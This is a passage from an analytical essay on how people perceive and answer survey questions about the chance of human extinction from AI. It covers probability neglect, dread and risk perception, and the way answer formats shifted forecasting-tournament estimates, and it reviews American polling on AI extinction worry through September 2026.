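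*Valuing Money and Things* found that people are usually less sensitive to probability when the outcome isn't money, and it offers an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but they have no number to multiply for a kiss or an electric shock. If this is right, even a calm reader may struggle to combine "all humans" with "10%".

Sunstein's own experiment was inconclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water, and varied both the size of the risk and how gruesome the description was. When the risk rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average amount they would pay rose only 2.7-fold with the plain description ($71 to $194) and 1.8-fold with the gruesome one ($133 to $241). The difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

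There is better evidence that emotions themselves ignore probability. In experiments Sunstein cites, people waiting for a possible electric shock showed stronger physical reactions when the shock would be more intense, but not when it was more likely. In another study, people offered less for investments that were more likely to lose money, but reported about the same worry whatever the chance of a loss. A reader might therefore feel much the same about "1%" and "10%" but still treat them differently when making a decision.

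### Dread

People's fear of a hazard often has little to do with how many people it kills. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as smoking, pesticides and nuclear power, on various qualities. The ratings fell into two main groups, "dread" and "unknown". "Dread" covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people without their consent, and "unknown" covered hazards that seemed new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both, and people wanted it regulated much more strictly than its death toll would suggest. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) also describes dread as a major influence in early studies of how people see risk.

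By Slovic's criteria, extinction by superintelligent AI should score near the top for both dread and the unknown. It would kill everyone, nobody could opt out, and the technology doesn't exist yet. A chatbot should score much lower on dread, because people choose to use it and can stop. Someone's answer to "How dangerous is AI?" may therefore depend on which of the two comes to mind.

Sandman's idea of outrage overlaps with dread. He and his colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses. When the risk was the same, people saw the waste as much more threatening and were more inclined to act. Outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

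How much people like a technology also affects how dangerous they think it is. In two experiments, Efendić and colleagues found that people who judged a technology to be riskier also judged it less beneficial, confirming a much-cited earlier result. In reality, risks and benefits often go together, as they do with AI if its most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasters are both partly right. Someone who finds AI useful may discount a warning about it for that reason alone, and someone who dislikes AI may believe the warning too readily.

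Researchers disagree about whether such reactions are mistakes. Slovic thinks the public's judgments reflect values that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as fairness and consent, and that experts should respect them. Sunstein accepts that people have such values but thinks probability neglect explains much of the disagreement between experts and the public. But he thinks it can be reasonable to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a danger. Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, so a reader who ignores the 10% and asks only whether extinction is possible is not clearly irrational.

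### Eight billion deaths

The other half of the calculation is the size of the loss. In the 1992 theory, each additional loss matters slightly less than the one before, so a loss a thousand times larger feels about 440 times as bad. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, think the effect can be far stronger. They distinguish valuing something by calculation, where the amount matters, from valuing it by feeling, where the amount makes little difference. Someone who goes by feeling may find eight million deaths and eight billion similarly horrifying, even though by calculation the second is a thousand times worse.

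In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested how people combine the size of a loss with its probability. They asked 185 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30%, or about 2.4 billion expected deaths. Their median estimate of the actual chance was 5%, which is still 400 million expected deaths. Chinese participants gave a median threshold of 40%.

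In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, some people first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because the comparison made them notice how much larger humanity is. But they were not significantly more willing than the other group to favour preventing extinction over issues such as healthcare and education. Coleman and colleagues also gave people a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by outcomes, which didn't change their priorities either.

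People's answers changed much more when they had to compare extinction with other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of people agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when a different group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above car crashes.

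Answers varied more for extinction than for any other issue. The standard deviation was 2.7 for extinction and no more than 2.2 for any other issue. If people had spread their answers evenly across the eight ranks, it would have been 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many near the bottom. This fits Sunstein's account of people treating a risk as either serious or nonexistent, though people may also disagree about whether governments should deal with present needs first.

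Sandman suggested that some people ignore extinction because they think nothing can prevent it. That doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 92% of the Americans in a survey by Coleman and colleagues thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

### Is extinction worse than the death of nearly everyone?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit about what makes extinction bad. It compares three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people agree that the last is the worst. But is the difference in badness greater between the first and second futures, or between the second and third?

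With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that killed 80% of them would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the step from 80% to extinction was the worse one because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent every future life. Someone who counts only the immediate deaths will think the step to 80% is much worse. Bostrom's conservative estimate of the number of future lives is 10^16, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Schubert and colleagues use "uniquely bad" to describe how extinction is seen by someone who thinks the step from 80% to 100% is the bigger one.

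The researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and, in a shorter version, with 196 Oxford students. They analysed the answers of those who had ranked the three futures in the expected order, at least two-thirds of nearly every group. The table shows the share of them who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
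|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors will have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to make people think less about immediate suffering. Both raised the share in Britain, but in the United States the difference for sterilisation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). A short reminder of the long-term consequences about doubled the share in both countries, so many people seem not to have considered future generations until someone mentioned them. The description of an excellent future had the largest effect, but it told people to assume something they did not otherwise believe. In an earlier survey, Schubert and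 colleagues found that Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

Even so, 78% of people in that survey called extinction bad, and respondents felt strongly that it needed to be prevented. Those who gave the majority answer were also paying attention to numbers, since 6.4 billion deaths are more than 1.6 billion. But they were counting the people who would die and leaving out those who would never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving them out is an ethical mistake.

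The result suggests that "extinction" and "a catastrophe that kills most people" will affect most readers of AI news in much the same way. If a reporter presents Christiano's estimate for the death of most humans as an estimate for extinction, the audience may see little difference, though Parfit would consider it a very large one.

### Will readers overreact to "10%" or ignore it?

The findings don't support one prediction for every reader, but they do suggest what makes the difference.

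Very few people are likely to round a 10% chance down to zero, as they might with the one-in-ten-million chance per century that Tegmark and Bostrom calculated for cosmic disasters. About three-quarters of Coleman and colleagues' participants put the chance of extinction this century at 1% or more without seeing an expert's estimate. If they ignore the headline, it is probably not because they think extinction is impossible.

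How easily people can picture the outcome probably matters more. In a study Sunstein describes, people offered more for flight insurance against losses from "terrorism" than for insurance against losses from any cause, which includes terrorism. AI Impacts found the same kind of reversal when its question about losing control of AI drew a higher median than its question about extinction from AI in general. Hubinger gave a number but didn't say how AI might kill everyone. Readers who imagined their own scenario, perhaps from a film or the Hugging Face attack, probably felt more alarm than those who saw only a percentage. How an estimate is written may also matter, since people sometimes react differently to a percentage and to "1 in X".

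Readers may also see several estimates at once. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people two accounts of a risk, one reassuring and one alarming, with one from the government and the other from industry. They gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever source it came from. An article that quotes Yampolskiy's 99.99% alongside LeCun's dismissal may therefore leave readers more worried than the average of the two would justify. But comparing the risk with other problems reduces concern, as the ranking of eight issues showed, so someone alarmed by the headline could still want the government to spend its money on hospitals.

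The effect of a warning may wear off as people go on living without the disaster it describes. Sunstein notes that people rush to buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, and that the number insured then falls steadily as memories fade. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the most weight to recent results. By 2030, someone frightened by Hubinger's post will have lived through four years in which AI did not kill everyone. Hubinger seems to think the risk is concentrated in the years after AI begins to improve itself. If so, those four years would be little evidence about the danger to come, but they could still make his warning feel exaggerated.

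## How likely does the public think extinction is, and why does the answer depend on the question?

When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how likely humanity is to die out this century, the median answer was 5%. A 2022 survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had found the same median for extinction by 2100. When the institute asked the same graduates again in a different format, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

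### The 2022 tournament

The graduates were a comparison group for the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on the risks in question.

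They estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100, from any cause and from particular causes such as AI. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Everyone first answered in private and then debated the questions in teams. The institute paid prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

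| Who answered | Format | Extinction by 2100, any cause (median) | Extinction by 2100, from AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates | percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Experts | percentage | 6% | 3% |
| The same graduates | "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The experts put the probability of extinction six times as high as the superforecasters did, but their probability of catastrophe was only about twice as high (20% against 9%), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate did not materially change either side's estimates. The AI experts did lower their estimate of extinction from AI from 6% to 3% during the tournament, but the superforecasters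 also lowered theirs, from 0.5% to 0.38%.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters earned their reputation in a programme meant to help intelligence analysts, which therefore needed questions that would be settled quickly (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). A good record on such questions is weak evidence of skill at judging an unprecedented event decades away.

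### The same people, asked for "1 in X"

In the follow-up survey, the institute first showed the graduates about ten probabilities for comparison. These included the chance that a tossed coin lands tails (1 in 2), that a person is killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and that a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100, and did the same for extinction from AI.

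The graduates' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 750,000 times lower in the second set of answers than in the first, and their median for AI was 600,000 times lower. Expected deaths for extinction from any cause fell from 400 million to about 530. In the second set, the typical graduate thought humanity was less likely to die out this century than a given baby was to become president.

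The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If the risk stayed the same in every later period, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, about a thousand times as long as the average mammal species. A 5% chance would mean about 1,500 years. Someone could defend the 5% by arguing that this century is unusually dangerous, but to defend 1 in 15 million they would have to believe that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI together add almost nothing to the risk.

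### Why did the answers fall so far?

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained that the examples were used because people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, the examples may have taught the graduates how to use very small numbers, and their second answers would be closer to what they had believed all along.

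But the examples may also have anchored them. Anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a number you have just seen, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In another survey, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that was left. Karger wasn't sure why. They might have been very bad at judging small chances, or they might just have meant that the risk was tiny.

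The first format could have distorted answers too. People mostly see percentages in places such as election forecasts, where the numbers run from about 1 to 99. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible may therefore treat 1% as the smallest available answer, even though they could write 0.0001%.

Or perhaps most of the graduates had no probability in mind. They may have felt that extinction was very unlikely and picked whatever number seemed to express that in the format they were given. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

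The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't separate these explanations by comparing its two surveys. A better test would randomly split people into four groups, who would answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples. If the examples cause the drop, people answering in percentages should also give tiny figures after reading that lightning kills about 0.0003% of people. If the format causes it, people answering "1 in X" should give estimates far below 1% without seeing any examples. People with no settled estimate should be influenced by both the format and the examples, and might answer differently if asked again a month later. The survey with the shortened list partly tested this, and its results suggest that the examples caused at least part of the drop.

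None of this would show which format produces more accurate estimates. To test that, researchers can ask about rare events whose frequency they already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and see which wording produces the most accurate answers. Karger described a project of this kind, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others.

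### Would experts shift as well?

Whether the format also changes experts' answers matters more for the news, because experts supply most of the numbers that make headlines. Karger said in the same interview that the institute had not yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. The institute had listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, and by late 2025 it was including tests of framing in a newer panel of AI experts. Without a direct comparison, nobody knows how much the experts' 3% depends on their having been asked for a percentage.

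The "1 in X" format would probably shift the experts' and superforecasters' answers less than it shifted the graduates', because many of the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%, so the percentage format clearly didn't confine them to whole numbers. But the shift among the graduates was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If "1 in X" lowered the experts' estimate for AI only a hundredfold, their 3% would become 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

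### How readers react to the two formats

Format also affects how people judge probabilities they are given. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is almost twice as high. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, because people focus on the number of deaths and pay too little attention to the size of the group.

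In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that a medical risk seems bigger when written as "1 in 12" than as "10 in 120", and called this the "1-in-X" effect. Denominator neglect would produce the opposite result. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues then ran five replications, three of which found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the effect remained, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but was smaller than Pighin's team had estimated. One possible reason for the effect is that a reader can easily imagine being the "1".

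The same effect could help explain why "1 in X" produced much lower estimates in the institute's survey, although the two findings may seem contradictory. If "1 in 1,000" feels like a larger chance than "0.1%", someone who wants to express a small chance will keep raising X until it feels small enough. But an effect of 0.4 standard deviations can't account for most of a 750,000-fold drop, so the examples or the lack of a settled belief probably mattered more. Changing Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "more than 1 in 10" in a headline might alarm readers more, but probably not by much.

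### One poll, three typical answers

The think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After weighting the answers to match the US population, it estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. It also estimated that 13% of people would answer exactly zero.

All of these can be true of the same set of answers. The table gives answers from a hundred imaginary people that would produce the figures Rethink Priorities reported.

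| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13 |
| 1% | 17 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 15% | 3 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 90% | 8 |

The most common answer is 1%, given by 17 of the hundred people. The median is 15%, though only three people gave that answer. The mean is 26% because the 28 people who said 50% or more raise it much more than the people near zero lower it. Rethink Priorities called its own average somewhat misleading and advised showing the whole distribution.

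The 2023 poll's median of 15% is also far above the graduates' 2%, although both surveys asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The graduates answered before most people had used a chatbot. They came largely from Britain and the United States, while the 2023 poll represented all American adults. That poll also asked people about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which may have made the danger seem more credible. Because of these differences, the gap between the medians doesn't measure how much public fear grew between 2022 and 2023.

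### Words, lists and time frames

Pollsters can ask for words instead of numbers, but people disagree about what the words mean. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites research in which people put a number on the word "possible", and the middle half of their answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Someone who calls extinction "slightly likely" might mean 1% or 15%.

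Time frames make a large difference in either format. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 9% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll shortly before had set no time limit, and 44% of its respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. The two surveys offered different answer options, but some of YouGov's respondents may also have been thinking of the very distant future.

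People are more likely to name AI as a threat if the pollster mentions it. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 17% who had chosen it from a list in a YouGov poll the year before. The opposite was true of climate change, which an estimated 58% would name unprompted but only 38% had chosen from the list. Most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked two threats instead of three, which would lower every figure on the list and makes the higher figure for AI more striking. Either the idea doesn't occur to people until they see it, or they are embarrassed to raise it themselves.

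The width of the answer boxes also matters. The Harvard audience's median of 50% was the middle of a box marked 40–60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the boxes among the possible reasons why this median was so far above that of AI researchers, who could write any number.

### The institute's newer results

The tournament's figures for AI are now four years old. Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the May and June 2026 wave, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match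 or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% is conditional on the rapid scenario coming true, and it covers catastrophes that up to 90% of people could survive, not just extinction. A headline such as "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be inaccurate unless it mentioned that the figure assumes the rapid scenario.

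The public thought a smaller disaster was less likely than the experts did. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 35% among the public, 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters had given the lowest estimates of extinction in 2022, so they seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that one would kill everybody.

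Experts and superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact faster than the public has. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's rating of how much AI will change society by 2040 rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, the average superforecaster's by 0.39, and the public's by only 0.07, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

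Both groups of forecasters have underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that their predictions of AI's scores on three standard tests were too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. This doesn't prove the 60% wrong, but someone who expected a solution within a year would have given a much higher figure for 2040.

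The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%, when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of at least half the world's population. A reporter could write that these experts are deeply divided about AI or that they largely agree, depending on which question the report uses.

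### What a headline can take from a public estimate

After the institute's two surveys, a newspaper could have accurately reported that the public saw a 2% chance of extinction from AI, or a 1 in 30 million chance. Both figures came from the same graduates. A reader who saw only one would take it as a fact about public opinion, although it depended largely on the questionnaire.

Comparisons between groups are misleading unless the groups answered in the same format. In percentages, the graduates gave estimates almost as high as the experts'. A reporter who compared the graduates' 1 in 30 million with the experts' 3% would make the public's estimate look 900,000 times lower, but the experts never answered in the "1 in X" format.

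Comparisons within one survey are safer. The graduates' median for AI was two-fifths of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered as "1 in X". The absolute figures were far lower in the "1 in X" format, but in both formats the graduates treated AI as a large part of a danger they thought unlikely. Changes over time can also be informative if a pollster asks a similar sample the same question in the same format each time.

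## Did the headlines change public opinion?

Since April 2023 the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This is probably the longest series of polls on AI and extinction to use the same wording. The share of worried people had already fallen and risen again before any newspaper printed Hubinger's "more than 10%". After his post, pollsters found a lot of fear, but most asked new questions, so few of their figures can show whether fear had grown.

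### One question, asked seven times

For the first reading, YouGov (2023) surveyed an unusually large sample of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. In the table, "concerned" combines people who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Very concerned | Concerned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
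| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |

Critics of the first poll suspected that YouGov had primed people to worry. Just before the extinction question, it had asked about a pause in AI development and quoted an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore moved the pause question later in the second poll, let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The result was again 46%, which is good evidence that the question order had not caused the worry.

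"Concerned" is a low bar, though, since 25% of people in the same poll said they were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). The word is also ambiguous, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out under the post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*. Some people may answer according to how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how terrible extinction would be. As long as YouGov keeps the wording, this ambiguity should affect every poll in roughly the same way, so changes in the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

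The largest change was a fall in worry. YouGov ran the first poll in April 2023, days after the open letter, and in the following weeks Hinton left Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction was published. YouGov (2023) found slightly less worry in November than in April, and YouGov (2024) found less again in March. By the end of 2024, only 36% were concerned, and this ten-point fall is far too big to be chance in samples of this size. Worry may have jumped in June 2023 and faded before November, as YouGov's table has no reading in between to rule this out, but any such jump lasted less than six months.

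YouGov's American polls also started too late to measure the first effect of the warnings. In Britain, according to New Humanist, the share of people who put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. ChatGPT and most of the early warnings came out between those two polls. American worry was probably near a peak when YouGov began polling.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with chatbots explains the decline. The share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% to 59% between March and December 2024. But in April 2023 frequent users were much more worried than people who never used AI (63% against 37%), and in late 2024 people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than average. Young people use AI more and worry more about extinction, so these comparisons can't show whether using a chatbot reduces worry.

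Worry then rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Each poll had about 1,100 respondents, so a six-point difference is only just larger than chance would often produce. The rise is more believable alongside the answers to another YouGov question, which asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects was 42% in March 2024, 34% that December, 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025. Worry about extinction fell and rose with this share, so it may partly reflect people's general mood about AI. That mood had hardly changed by spring 2026, when 46% expected negative effects (YouGov, 2026).

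### Liberals moved, conservatives didn't

In September 2026 the company published a new comparison under the headline *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Since 2023, the share who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Those figures leave out moderates, so they don't give a new national total for the table. For illustration, if three adults in ten are liberals and other groups' figures stayed the same, the liberals' 19-point rise would raise the national figure by about six points, to roughly half of all adults. That would be slightly above the previous high in the series.

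The comparison also has a three-year gap, and other polls suggest that liberals changed their minds well before Hubinger wrote anything. The best evidence is Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). It found that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, almost the same increase as YouGov's. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had already found in December 2025 that the share of liberal voters who were extremely or very worried about AI was 13 points higher than two years before.

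None of this appears in Pew's totals. The share of all adults who were more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, because a 14-point fall in concern among conservative Republicans cancelled out the rise among liberals. The totals alone would suggest that three years of warnings had not changed opinion. The only big jump in Pew's series came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

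Headlines about extinction seem unlikely to have moved one side and not the other. Conservatives probably saw plenty of them, since right-leaning outlets had covered existential risk at least as much as left-leaning ones. Politics seems a better explanation for the difference. Trump wants AI developed quickly, and some people's views of him probably affect how they answer questions about AI. Candidates had also been arguing about data centres and jobs for months before the midterm elections.

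### What pollsters found in September 2026

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting five days after Hubinger's post and one day after Amodei's essay. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Trump voters and Democratic voters were equally likely to choose "almost certainly", but 26% of Democratic voters chose "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters.

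Politico added the three groups together and wrote that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams reported this as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although someone who ticks "moderate risk" may not be afraid. The 63% don't necessarily agree with Hubinger either, since people attach very different percentages to a word like "moderate". The 17% who were almost certain can hardly have taken their view from a researcher who thinks humanity will probably survive.

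CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted development slowed but not stopped. "Harm people" is much weaker than "extinction" and could cover a single accident with a self-driving car.

In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% called AI's present effect on society negative, up from 36% in August. Only 11% called it positive, and the other half gave no clear view. Asked about slowing AI down, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

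YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that, in a poll for the Economist conducted between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A respondent could give that answer because of fake videos, without thinking of extinction.

The highest number came on 30 September, after three weeks of headlines about AI killing everyone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. But when Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

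### Why the polls can't be joined into a trend

Plotting only three of these polls would make fear of AI appear to rise sharply. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults in a YouGov poll for Yahoo thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity someday, ten points above YouGov's 43% from June 2025. Politico's 63% would then look like another ten-point rise. The table shows how this trend changes when other polls are included.

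| Fieldwork | Question, in short | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
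| Released 30 September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

The results in the table can't be read as one series because the questions differ. Some are about a feeling and others about a likelihood, and "could threaten", "moderate risk" and "high risk" set very different thresholds. In the third row, YouGov did not name AI as the technology. Read as one series, the results would mean that fear halved between October 2025 and June 2026, nearly tripled by the end of September and then fell by more than half within weeks. Nothing that happened in the world could explain those changes, but the differences between the questions do.

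The Yahoo question was also part of a list of statements, and people judged the likelihood of each in turn. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Since 61% and 53% add up to 114%, at least 14% must have thought both this and AI destroying humanity were likely. Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a less intelligent system could still destroy humanity with the right weapons. But the overlap suggests that some people call most statements in a poll likely, and that a single question making them choose between outcomes would give lower figures.

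Small changes in wording affect poll results much less than changes in what people are asked to judge. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in AI development and randomly gave people one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it gave the case for a pause, and 60% when it gave both sides. Polls that ask people to judge different things can't be compared, and a newspaper graph that puts them under a single label such as "fear of AI extinction" hides the difference.

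Quinnipiac's 73% may not be a new high, because the closest earlier survey found similar numbers. In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which 75% of Democratic voters and 78% of Republican voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Then, as now, fewer people were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's usual question put that share at 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November. The 2023 survey covered voters and Quinnipiac's covered all adults, so they aren't comparable enough to prove that opinion stayed the same over the three years.

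The option of not answering also affects poll results. In YouGov's first poll, 13% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival. If some people who would have ticked "not sure" said "somewhat concerned" when a pollster pressed them, Quinnipiac's figure would be higher than YouGov's without anyone being more worried.

### The two questions that can be compared

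Two of these September polls repeated a question from earlier in 2026. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose three points between August and September, to its highest level since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could move the difference by nearly four points in either direction, so the rise may not be real.

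*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September, after the resignation, Hubinger's number and Amodei's essay, Quinnipiac put the share at 53%. The rise therefore came before all three, and Quinnipiac detected no further increase after them.

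Neither question mentions extinction, so opinions about it may have changed even though the answers to these two questions did not. A reader could come to believe that AI might kill everyone and still expect it to be useful at work. But the comparisons make it unlikely that Americans turned against AI in general in September.

### Other things that happened

Even if worry about extinction did rise in September, the 10% figure would be only one of several possible reasons, and the timing of the polls makes them hard to separate. Politico, CBS, Reuters and the Economist all began interviewing after 12 September, when Amodei published his essay. By then, warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei were all in the news.

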